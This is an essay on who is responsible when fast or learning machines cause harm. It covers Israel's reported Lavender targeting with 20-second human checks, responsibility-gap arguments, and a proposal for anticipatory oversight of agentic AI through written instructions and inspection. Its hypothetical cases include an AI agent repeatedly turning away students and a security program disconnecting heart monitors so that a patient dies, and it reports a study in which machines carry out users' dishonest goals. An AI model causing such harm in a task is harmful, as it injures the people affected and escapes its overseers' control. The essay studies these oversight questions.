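According to Fortune (2024), the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024 that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza. Longreads (2024) reprints a passage in which an intelligence source says that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing.

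If this is accurate, the source decided only whether the target was a man, for which 20 seconds may be enough, and accepted the software's classification of him as a fighter. According to the same passage, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone. The people who gave that approval had far more time to consider it than anyone had to consider a single target.

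They could also have assigned more analysts. At 20 seconds each, checking 10,000 targets takes about 56 hours. At an hour each, it takes 10,000 hours, or roughly a month for 60 analysts. Whoever sets the number of analysts and the pace of the bombing largely determines whether the analysts' approvals can be decisions.

The Israel Defense Forces disputed the report in a reply to the Guardian. The IDF denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that each is lawful.

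Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. The crucial question is what happened after the software's initial screening. Both accounts could be true if analysts did not follow the directives. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect, and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the important decision was how much risk of error to accept, and commanders made it in advance.

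*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, giving an analyst an hour would help only if she had better evidence than the tools provide.

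The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international rules that ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, ban those designed to attack people, and restrict the rest. Governments have been discussing such weapons at the UN, where an expert group is due to report by the end of 2026. A May 2025 draft, which Kahn and colleagues quote, would have governments take steps to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. Training alone could not do this for an analyst with 20 seconds per target, so any such rule would also have to cover workload.

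### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. Blaming that person protects the system's makers and the managers who chose it, as the crumpling front of a car protects the passengers in a crash. Fink uses the term "liability sponge" for a similar idea, that an organisation may keep someone near a machine mainly to soak up responsibility when it fails.

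Such blame is unfair to the person and leaves the cause in place. If Citigroup had dismissed the trader and kept the same warnings and limits, another trader could have made the same mistake. The regulators avoided this by penalising the firm.

Not everyone involved in a failure is a crumple zone, though. The Citigroup trader saw the correct total and could have cancelled the order, and so deserved some of the blame. A reviewer who misses one dangerous command after 50 harmless ones has a much better excuse, because almost everyone would have missed it too. She should still explain what she saw and did.

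### The duty to refuse an impossible job

Someone might reply that the reviewer is to blame for agreeing to the job in the first place. Nobody can properly check a thousand targets in a day, but each time she signs, she tells others that she has checked one, and they may rely on that. If she refused to sign, her superiors might have to admit that nobody was checking, and then slow down or find more staff.

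This argument is good when the person knows that the job is impossible and the stakes are high. An analyst who knows that her 20-second checks lead to bombs being dropped on people's homes has a strong duty to refuse, even if refusing damages her career. Her responsibility then traces back to her choice to keep doing the job, which she had time to think about even though she had almost no time for each target.

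The argument is weaker for people who don't know they can't do the job. Yan's participants felt in control while approving many actions outside the agent's task, and a new reviewer may take weeks to notice how little she catches. Refusing can also have far worse consequences for some people than others. A conscript may face prison, while a well-paid engineer can probably find another job. And a reviewer may reasonably fear that whoever replaces her will be less careful, although almost anyone who takes part in something wrong could use that excuse.

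When she should have refused, she is to blame for putting her name to a check she knew was not real, which may be serious in itself, but not for everything that follows. The managers who designed the job deserve more of the blame for the harm, as they do in the case of the junior employee watching the trading screen.

A reviewer with too many cases can often do something short of resigning. She could tell her manager in writing that she can properly check only 40 of the 400 cases she gets each day, and then mark the rest as unchecked. Her manager would then have to hire more reviewers, cut the number of cases, or let the unchecked ones through under the manager's own name.

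## The argument that nobody is responsible

When a manager approves cases under her own name without checking them, other people can at least ask her about them. Some philosophers think that with certain machines, nobody could fairly be held responsible. They argue that the programmer could not have predicted what the machine would do, the user could not have stopped it, and the machine itself cannot deserve blame. If they are right, nobody is to blame for some harms that seem to be somebody's fault.

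### Machines that learn on the job

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, because everybody knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For more complicated machines, the instructions tell the user what to expect, and the user accepts responsibility for the machine by using it.

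A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement, because nobody can list in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns when people in an office tower tend to travel. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias's argument runs roughly like this:

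1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over an act that they could neither predict nor prevent.
3. Machines that learn during use sometimes do things that nobody could have predicted or prevented.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things these machines do.

Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it will have to deal with the gap in its moral practice and its laws.

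Premises 2 and 3 seem to require very exact predictions. Matthias considers the reply that people can predict the lifts statistically, and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people rarely have guarantees. Another of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer in places without a specialist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted a greater risk of false alarms, because missing a cancer would be worse. They knew that some healthy patients might get a frightening diagnosis. They could not predict which ones, but they still had a good deal of control.

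Speed already plays a part in Matthias's argument. He says nobody can supervise a machine in real time if it works too fast and handles too many variables, as a computer does when it runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. In his first example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, and a radio signal takes 20 minutes to travel between the planets. She sees a hole at least 20 minutes late, and her order to stop takes another 20 minutes to arrive, so even a vehicle moving at walking pace is too fast for her to stop in time.

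Matthias says that if the vehicle falls into the hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost as it does for other accidents. That seems right if the technician drove carefully and the engineers did what they could, but wrong if the engineers knew about the delay and could easily have made the vehicle able to stop by itself.

### Sparrow's killer robot

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers after recognizing that they have laid down their weapons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial.

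The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns may make choices they didn't predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow thinks the commander is not responsible once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because he does not control the choice. The commander accepted a risk when he sent the aircraft, but in Sparrow's view this differs from accepting the risk that a shell might miss its target. The aircraft cannot be responsible either, since nobody could punish it unless it could suffer.

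Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use. He thinks that for a war to be just, people must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, because enemies and their grieving relatives deserve at least that much respect. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects that air combat will often move too fast for a person to decide, and that weapons that wait for approval will be at a serious disadvantage. In his argument, speed explains why armies will give up control, but the gap in responsibility comes from the weapon's power to choose.

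Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but cannot be fully responsible for them. When child armies kill civilians, he says, nobody is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. An officer who gives a child a gun knows that something terrible may happen and that he will not be able to control it, so he is responsible if the child kills civilians. This seems more convincing, since few people would accept the officer's excuse that the child chose the targets. His lack of control is part of what made arming the child wrong.

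Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for the robots' actions, as if signing a blank cheque. A general who did this would give the victims' families someone to question. But accepting responsibility could not make him deserve blame for something he neither foresaw nor should have prevented, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's theft does not become a thief.

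### A machine that is too fast to stop

Arming a child is always wrong, but using a fast machine may be reasonable. This difference makes another argument possible, which Kiener presents in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, a 2022 post on an Oxford University blog. Kiener points out that AI systems can work too fast for people to intervene. People can still decide whether to use a system, but if that decision is justified, and neither negligent nor reckless, it may not be enough to make anyone responsible for a bad outcome.

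Suppose the head of IT at a hospital installs a program that disconnects any device on the network that seems to be under attack. Malicious software could spread through the hospital in minutes, so the program acts within a twentieth of a second, without asking anyone. Installing it looks like an easy decision. Over ten years, attacks would seriously harm 20 patients without the program and none with it, though the program itself would seriously harm one patient by disconnecting a device it should have left connected.

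One night, the company that makes the hospital's heart monitors sends them a software update. The monitors all contact the company's server at once, and the program responds as if this were an attack. It cuts them off from the screen at the nurses' station. Ten minutes later a patient's heart stops, no alarm reaches the nurses, and he dies. Applied to this case, the argument from speed is:

1. Someone is to blame for the death only if she could have stopped the program in time or was at fault in an earlier choice.
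2. Nobody can stop a program that acts within a twentieth of a second.
3. The decision to install the program was justified, so nobody was at fault earlier.
4. So nobody is to blame for the death.

The handbook chapter probably conflicts with premise 1, since it says that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for what comes of it, even if nobody punishes them. But the premise seems right about blame. A doctor who prescribes the best available drug is not to blame if it causes a rare reaction, although she should explain to the patient what happened.

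Premise 2 is true of the disconnection, but the patient died ten minutes later. If the program had sounded an alarm at the nurses' station, a nurse could have checked on him. People can sometimes undo what a fast machine has done, or limit its effects, before it hurts anyone.

The main problem is that premise 3 treats installing the program as a single decision. The head of IT also decided whether to exempt medical equipment, whether to add an alarm, and how to test the program. Installing it may have been far better than doing nothing, while leaving out the exemption was careless. The benefit of installing the program would not excuse that carelessness, just as saving a patient's life does not excuse a surgeon for leaving a sponge inside him.

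The argument from speed therefore works only if all these smaller choices were reasonable too. Sometimes they were, and in those cases nobody is to blame.

### Could she have foreseen it?

Blaming the head of IT for the missing exemption is an example of tracing. She could do nothing that night, but she had control when she set up the program.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that many cases that seem suitable for tracing fail the epistemic condition, because the person had control over the earlier choice but could not have known what it would lead to. One case in this debate is Jeff the Jerk, a middle manager who is cruel when he tells colleagues they have lost their jobs, out of habits he picked up at fifteen to impress his friends. People would blame him, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen the redundancies.

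Vargas sees three responses to this problem. Philosophers can give up tracing, refine what they mean by the knowledge that responsibility requires, or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

Whether the head of IT could have foreseen what happened depends on how one describes it.

| Description of what happened | Could she have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The program made a mistake | Yes, almost certainly |
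| It cut off equipment that a patient needed | Yes, if she had thought about it |
| It cut off every heart monitor after an update | Probably not |
| It led to this patient's death that night | No |

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied to Vargas in *Truth About Tracing* that none of his cases meets all the conditions needed to pose a problem for tracing. According to Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, they trace blame to an earlier time by finding the right description of the later conduct. It might be enough, for example, that Jeff could have foreseen at fifteen that he would treat people badly. Shabo thinks this may work for Vargas's own examples but does not solve the problem for tracing. Timpe (2011) argues in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that a closer look at the epistemic condition makes tracing much less problematic.

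One difficulty is deciding how general the description may be. Everyone who installs software knows that something might go wrong, but that knowledge can't make them all to blame for whatever does. Kiener likewise suggests that knowing that self-driving cars "sometimes hit people" may be too vague.

For machines, a reasonable test is whether the description of the harm is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Something might go wrong" is too vague, but "it might cut off equipment that a patient needs" suggests exempting that equipment. The exemption would have saved the patient no matter what caused the program's error. By this test, the head of IT knew enough to be at fault, even though nobody could have predicted the update's effect.

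Now suppose she did exempt the medical equipment, but the program shut down the lifts, which a contractor had secretly connected to the same network. A patient died on the way to surgery. Unless she should have checked for hidden connections, she could not have foreseen this even in general terms. Vargas's objection succeeds in this case, and nobody can trace the death to a fault of hers.

Tracing may not be necessary. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016) reports Matt King's view that recklessness or negligence can fully explain why people are responsible in these cases. If so, the head of IT is to blame for carelessly leaving out the exemption, and nobody has to connect that blame to the death. A head of IT at another hospital who was just as careless but lucky would then seem equally blameworthy. Most people would probably blame the first more. Tracing fits that reaction better, but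 it is hard to say why luck should make such a difference.

### Do responsibility gaps exist?

If every earlier choice was reasonable and the patient died anyway, nobody is to blame. But this is a responsibility gap only if somebody ought to be to blame. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher reports Daniel Tigard's argument that there is no gap either way. Tigard argues that nothing is missing if people can trace responsibility to someone, and that if they can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) report a similar view from Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who think that in such cases either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless.

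This argument is persuasive about blame. People sometimes die in hospital through nobody's fault, and a computer's involvement does not put someone at fault. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps might reply that the program, unlike lightning, selected the monitors and cut them off, which is the kind of thing people get blamed for.

Himmelreich's definition, which Mainz and colleagues quote, captures this thought. A gap arises when something that can act but cannot be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who did it would have been. A nurse who unplugged every heart monitor on a whim would certainly be to blame, so by comparison with her, the patient's death seems to reveal a gap. But a technician who cut the monitors off because she honestly mistook the update for an attack might not be to blame. She seems the fairer comparison, and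 if so, there is no gap.

Even if responsibility gaps exist, they may be harmless. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) counts Himmelreich and Königs among the philosophers who accept that gaps exist but see no problem in them, although Mainz and colleagues list Königs among those who doubt that gaps are possible. One worry is that the public will lose trust in the law if nobody is punished for a terrible harm. According to Gogoshin, Königs replies that courts can justify sanctions by their future effects, and that such sanctions can satisfy people's desire for justice.

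The handbook chapter argues that people can often achieve the purposes of blame in other ways. If a hiring program ignores every woman's application, a programmer may be able to fix it without punishing anyone. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, a funeral can show that his life mattered. But by the time the programmer fixes the program, women have already missed out on jobs, and a firm that expects no penalty for the first mistake has less reason to look for it. And a funeral doesn't tell the soldier's family why he died.

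These arguments suggest paying less attention to who deserves blame and more to how much control people keep. Even if the patient's death was nobody's fault, the hospital can still work out whether a program should be able to cut off a heart monitor at all, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Some of the disagreement is about what makes someone responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon distinguish two views. On one, facts about a person, such as her control and knowledge, determine whether she is responsible. On the other, it depends on people's practice of holding each other responsible, through reactions such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who holds the practice-based view and also believes in responsibility gaps. This makes sense, because people nearly always find someone to resent after a disaster. But they may resent the wrong person,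 such as a night technician who could not have prevented it, so a defender of this view has to explain when resentment is fitting.

### People lack control and self-knowledge too

The argument that nobody is responsible seems to require more control and knowledge to hold someone responsible than people have even without machines. A surgeon who doesn't realise that she becomes impatient at the end of a long shift may snap at a nurse without expecting to or being able to stop herself. As Danaher notes, sceptics about free will point out that nobody is in complete control of their life.

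Gogoshin argues that responsibility gaps are not unique to AI, because the whole practice of blaming and praising people is flawed. On this view, the way people make decisions and the aims of the people behind AI systems matter more morally.

One can accept the comparison and still assign blame. If the head of IT is excused because she could not foresee the exact act or interrupt it, the surgeon should be excused as well. Either hardly anyone is to blame for anything, or blame requires less control than the argument assumes. The second seems more likely, since people can reasonably expect the surgeon to learn how she behaves when tired and to do something about it.

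The surgeon still differs from the hospital's program in an important way. The nurse can ask the surgeon why she snapped, and the surgeon can apologise and try to change. The program may produce a record of what it did, but it has no duty to explain its actions, so a person has to explain them.

### Which gaps does speed widen?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in culpability, or blame, from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Speed affects these four gaps differently.

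| Gap | What may be missing | Does speed widen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom people can fairly blame | Yes for the person on duty, much less for those who set up the system |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part to those affected | Mainly if nobody keeps good records |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Yes, if decisions outnumber the explanations staff can give |
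| Active responsibility | Someone who takes on the duty to prevent harm | Yes, if people think nothing depends on them |

The hospital's program could record why it cut off each device, and the head of IT could study its reasons the next morning. The dead man's family can wait a few days for an explanation, so moral accountability does not depend on how fast the program acted. A program that kept no record would have left the family without an explanation even if it had acted more slowly, unless someone had been watching.

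Public accountability is more vulnerable because fast systems usually make many decisions. Suppose a benefits office uses software that decides 10,000 applications in an hour and refuses half of them. If one in ten of the refused applicants asks for an explanation, and each explanation takes half an hour, the office needs 250 hours of staff time to explain one hour's decisions. That is more than six working weeks for one person. The office can hire more people or slow down the software.

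Active responsibility is about the future. A night technician who knows he cannot stop the program may reasonably give up watching it. The danger is that the head of IT reasons the same way, even though she could change its settings tomorrow.

Kiener suggests that losing answerability could be serious even where losing blame would not be, because people owe each other explanations as citizens, friends and fellow moral agents. This supports worrying more about accountability than about finding someone to punish. It also means that people can still owe an explanation after an accident for which nobody is to blame.

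### Should people welcome some gaps?

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument is about tragic choices, in which moral demands conflict and any decision leaves something important undone. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, doctors had to decide which patients would get ventilators. People can deny that such a choice is tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt.

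Passing a choice to someone else usually just moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. A machine could make a tragic choice without suffering. Danaher thinks people would get the full benefit of this only if they also stopped looking for someone to hold responsible. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable.

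Danaher accepts that a lottery suits some evenly balanced choices, such as which two of three sailors stay on a raft that can only hold two. But he thinks that other choices, such as how to divide money among hospitals, need someone or something to weigh the reasons, which a lottery cannot do.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who hand a decision to a machine remain as responsible as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that a person can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they would be to blame for making it. For example, two farmers who can't agree how to divide a field fairly may do well to let an arbitrator decide. This is a good reply about blame, but both farmers accept the arbitrator, while patients who lose out under a hospital's software have rarely agreed to its use.

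Organisations may also use machines to hide their part in a harm. Danaher discusses critics who accuse Facebook of this after its automated system helped advertisers target antisemites. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. That would help, but the managers who want to avoid blame may well run the discussion.

People also have to tell a machine how to weigh the competing demands, or at least choose how to train it. Deciding in advance how much a patient's age should count may be more painful than leaving it to a doctor's judgment. Danaher accepts this, but suggests that designers could sometimes deliberately make a system opaque, so that nobody has to see exactly how it makes the trade-off. This seems a poor choice, because it spares the designers some discomfort but makes it harder to tell a family why their father did not get a ventilator.

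Mainz and colleagues defend responsibility gaps even where the choice isn't tragic. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an equally accurate AI system to decide who gets financial aid. Either will wrongly refuse some people, but if officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for them. In another example, parents learn that their daughter Anna has been in a fight and hope that the other girl started it, even if nobody will ever find out.

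Mainz and colleagues claim only that this is one reason to prefer the AI system, and that other reasons may outweigh it. The reason seems fairly weak, because an official who makes an honest mistake has done little wrong, a careless official can usually take more care, and the applicant goes without the money in every case.

Speed does little to strengthen either defence of responsibility gaps. A hospital can discuss a rule for sharing out ventilators weeks before a shortage, however quickly a machine later applies that rule.

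### What speed takes away

An airbag inflates before the driver can react. If it injures her in a minor bump, people ask who decided how hard an impact should trigger it. The airbag was too fast for anyone to stop, but people don't conclude that nobody is responsible, because the engineers had as long as they needed to choose the setting.

A machine that keeps learning raises a harder problem, because the people who set it up may not know what it will later do. That weakens the case for tracing responsibility back to their earlier choice. Many AI systems are both fast and hard to predict, and people can easily blame their speed for trouble caused by their unpredictability. If the hospital's program had cut off only one device an hour, the head of IT would have been no better able to foresee the update's effect. But only one monitor would have gone silent in the first hour, and someone might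 have noticed before the program cut off another.

People also have more reason to be careful beforehand when nobody can step in later. With a slow program, the head of IT could perhaps have left out the exemption and relied on the night technician to refuse a bad disconnection. With a fast one, the technician can't correct her mistake, which gives him a much better excuse and makes her omission worse.

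Sometimes people have to make the earlier choice in a hurry too. If she had installed the program ten minutes before an attack already under way reached intensive care, it would be fair to judge her only by what a competent person could think of in ten minutes. If the hospital's managers had known about such attacks for years, they would still have to explain why they had nothing ready.

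## Responsibility through instructions given in advance

The hospital's managers could have prepared for an attack by deciding what the program was for, which equipment it must never disconnect, and when it had to call a nurse. Some philosophers think people should do most of their deliberating about fast machines before the machines act, by settling each machine's purposes, limits and priorities, and when it should ask a person. Those people would then be responsible for the instructions they gave. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) work out this proposal in detail in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

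It goes further than setting a limit, because a spending cap would not have helped the hardware owner's agent choose the orders she wanted.

### Meaningful human control

The proposal draws on a debate about autonomous weapons. Officials and scholars widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they disagreed about what that required. Some thought existing NATO procedures could be enough, since people plan an attack and choose the weapons beforehand. Others insisted that someone must decide on each attack shortly before it starts.

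Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. According to Baum and colleagues, that person has to understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to answer for it. An organisation therefore has to make sure in advance that there will be such a person, rather than only looking for an earlier choice to blame after an accident.

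A system tracks a reason if a change in that reason would change how the system behaves. For example, a weapon tracks its commander's concern for civilians only if that concern affects when the weapon fires.

Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine, and watching may not be enough to meet them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone can be "in the loop" but have too little information, or be able to influence only the less important parts of what happens. By this standard, an analyst who approves a target every 20 seconds may have less control than the engineer who chose an airbag's setting years ago.

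### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that can switch between a human driver and an automatic one. According to Baum and colleagues, they distinguish reasons by their closeness to the act. A near reason, such as the reason to brake now, bears on one act at one moment. Distant reasons include values, the duties of a job, and plans, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car could brake for every pedestrian and still fail to track that plan if it took the most dangerous road because it was the shortest.

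This distinction matters for fast machines because near reasons come and go too quickly for people to consider them, while distant reasons usually last. A driver can tell the car before she leaves that she would rather be late than take risks.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group leader who has an AI agent handle her correspondence. This "secretary agent" sorts messages, drafts replies, and arranges or declines meetings. It handles dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would take up most of the time she hoped to save.

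The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting it turns down, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, and one of them gradually loses contact with her supervisor. The group leader would be appalled, since she thinks mentoring is one of her main duties, but she could have read any single refusal without finding anything wrong with it.

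### What to put in the instructions

Baum and colleagues call the full set of instructions a "normative agenda" and think it will normally have four kinds of content. The examples here are what the group leader might write.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages and keep time free for supervision |
| Limits | Never send anyone an unpublished manuscript |
| Considerations | Students depend on her, while most journalists can ask someone else |
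| Conditions for asking | Ask before declining the same student twice |

The last instruction would have caught the problem early because it is triggered by a pattern rather than a single refusal. It also involves her again only when she has something to decide, which is a better use of her attention than 200 requests for approval.

Human secretaries need less explicit instructions than AI agents because they learn a lot from working in a department, and their manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues think people cannot rely on an AI agent to learn these things and so need to write more of them down.

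No list of instructions will cover everything, though. The group leader may want to turn down all unsolicited requests from journalists, then get one from an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues therefore don't require complete instructions. They want her to give her reasons as well as her rules, so that the agent can use those reasons when a rule doesn't fit, and to mark the questions she hasn't settled.

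Many of these reasons come from her job. She owes supervision to her students and confidentiality to her institution, even if she forgets to write these duties down. One objection to the tracking condition is that if a reason applies to everyone, as the reason to prevent suffering may, the fact that a machine tracks it does not show who is responsible for the machine. Baum and colleagues reply that the agent tracks the reasons that come with her particular roles. This reply works well for a supervisor or a surgeon, but someone who uses an agent to plan a holiday has fewer settled duties.

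### Running and inspecting

The group leader will probably get the instructions wrong at first, so Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which she specifies them, lets the agent run, inspects what it did, and revises them before it continues. She might also test a draft on simulated messages before the agent runs.

Inspection can reveal expectations that the person who wrote the instructions didn't know she had. For example, she may not think to mention supervision until she sees that students are missing out. Inspection can also show her where the agent had to choose between two aims because she hadn't ranked them. It also gives people affected by the agent a chance to object.

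Instructions can guide a machine at any speed, but people still need time to inspect its work and revise them. Suppose the agent wrongly declines nine supervision requests a week. If the leader inspects its work every Friday, it will have declined about nine before she notices, but if she waits until the end of a 12-week term, it will have declined 108. If a university gave the same instructions to a hundred such agents, they would wrongly decline 900 requests in the first week. The more often the same instructions are used, the sooner someone needs to check them.

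### Four ways it can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which help to show who has to answer for the missed supervision.

| Failure | What happens to the students | Who mainly has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader never mentions supervision | The group leader |
| Translation | She mentions it, but the system cannot turn her instruction into a usable form | The developer |
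| Compliance | The agent has a usable instruction and does not follow it | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the pattern of refusals | The group leader if she didn't look, the developer if the records were unreadable |

It may be hard to tell whether an instruction was badly written or the agent misinterpreted it. Suppose a user writes "give students reasonable priority" and the agent still declines nine of their requests. She can complain that anyone would have known what she meant, and the developer can reply that she should have been clearer. One test is whether a competent new secretary, given the same instructions, would probably have made the same mistake. If so, the instruction was too vague. If not, responsibility depends partly on what the developer told her, since a developer who advertises an agent that understands ordinary instructions can hardly blame her for writing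 one.

More than one person may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that holding the developer more responsible does not make the group leader less responsible. If the group leader gave poor instructions and the records were unreadable, the student can demand a full explanation from both.

### Answerable without being at fault

Now suppose the group leader wrote good instructions and checked them every week. A confidential draft still gets out, through an exchange unlike any the agent had handled before. Baum and colleagues think that she must answer for it even though she did nothing wrong. They call this "strict moral answerability", a notion that Kiener developed in earlier work. Their argument goes roughly like this:

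1. A person's role can give her a duty to guard against certain types of harm.
2. When she uses an AI agent, she carries out that duty by setting, checking and revising its instructions.
3. So she had an opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, even if she could not have foreseen this instance of it.
4. Anyone who had such a duty and such an opportunity must answer to the people harmed, whether or not she was at fault.
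5. So the group leader must answer for the leaked draft.

Premise 2 may be too narrow if it means that the supervisor's only task is inspection. A supervisor who hasn't seen a student for a month should go and find the student, whatever the agent's records show. Baum and colleagues could save the premise by counting this as part of inspection, but inspection would then be a much larger job than reading logs.

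The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject premise 4. He thinks a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what happened. If nobody could have foreseen the leak, the group leader had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that taking precautions is already a way of responding to those reasons. The group leader restricted what the agent could send because leaks harm people, so she had an opportunity to respond to that reason before the leak.

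The reply shows that she could respond to the general risk. It does not quite show that she owes an explanation when her response was as good as anyone could ask for. A better reason to think she owes one is that the collaborator whose draft leaked does not know how careful she was. He trusted her with the draft, and she put it within the agent's reach. It would be strange to make him prove that she did something wrong before he is entitled to an explanation, since he may need the explanation to find out.

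When she has to answer for what the agent did, she can reply in several ways. She might justify it, or admit that it was wrong but give an excuse. She might show that the agent did not cause the harm, or that guarding against it was never part of her role. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. Baum and colleagues think she can be blamed only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

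Like tracing, the argument depends on how people describe the type of harm. If the type is "something goes wrong with her correspondence", she has to answer for almost anything. But a broad description is less worrying here than it was for blame, because having to explain oneself is usually a lighter burden than deserving blame. Baum and colleagues say that strict answerability does not settle who should pay compensation, and they leave aside cases with several principals or agents that negotiate with each other.

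### Luck and the appearance of control

Two group leaders might give their agents the same instructions, which don't mention supervision. One leader's students plan weeks ahead and get all their meetings, while the other's ask the day before, and one of them loses a whole term. It seems unfair to judge the second leader more harshly for what her students happened to do.

Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal changes where luck enters but doesn't remove it. A principal who gives instructions depends on whether they happen to cover the cases that come up, rather than on whether the agent happens to act well without them. They reply that a principal is answerable either way, and that luck affects only whether she can justify or excuse what happened.

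This approach is better at settling who must answer for an outcome than how much they are to blame. As with the two equally careless heads of IT, it remains unclear whether the lucky one deserves less blame. Regular inspection at least makes luck matter less, because the unlucky leader discovers the problem after a week instead of a term.

In practice, a set of instructions and a monthly inspection could make people feel in control when they are not. Someone can sign an inspection record without reading it, just as they can sign an approval. Baum and colleagues accept this, and claim only that their requirements make such a pretence easier to recognise.

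The group leader can test whether her instructions change the agent's behavior. For example, she could add a line that puts supervision ahead of journalists, then run last week's messages through a copy of the agent that cannot send anything. If the copy declines the same nine students, the new instruction did not change its decisions about them. This test applies the tracking condition directly and is better evidence of control than signed records.

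### Do people give vague instructions on purpose?

The proposal assumes that people want their instructions to be clear. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when a vague instruction could earn them money.

In the first study, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple machine, which they instructed in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 people, let those who had a machine choose whether to use it. About half did, and the results were very similar to those of the first study.

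| How people reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Did it themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | They chose the accurate examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | They chose "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

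People who wrote rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a one. People who used the dial only had to turn it towards "maximize profit". In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan compares turning the dial to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only one counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also compared the total of the reported rolls, which doesn't have this problem, and their main findings held. They got similar results when they changed the labels on the dial.

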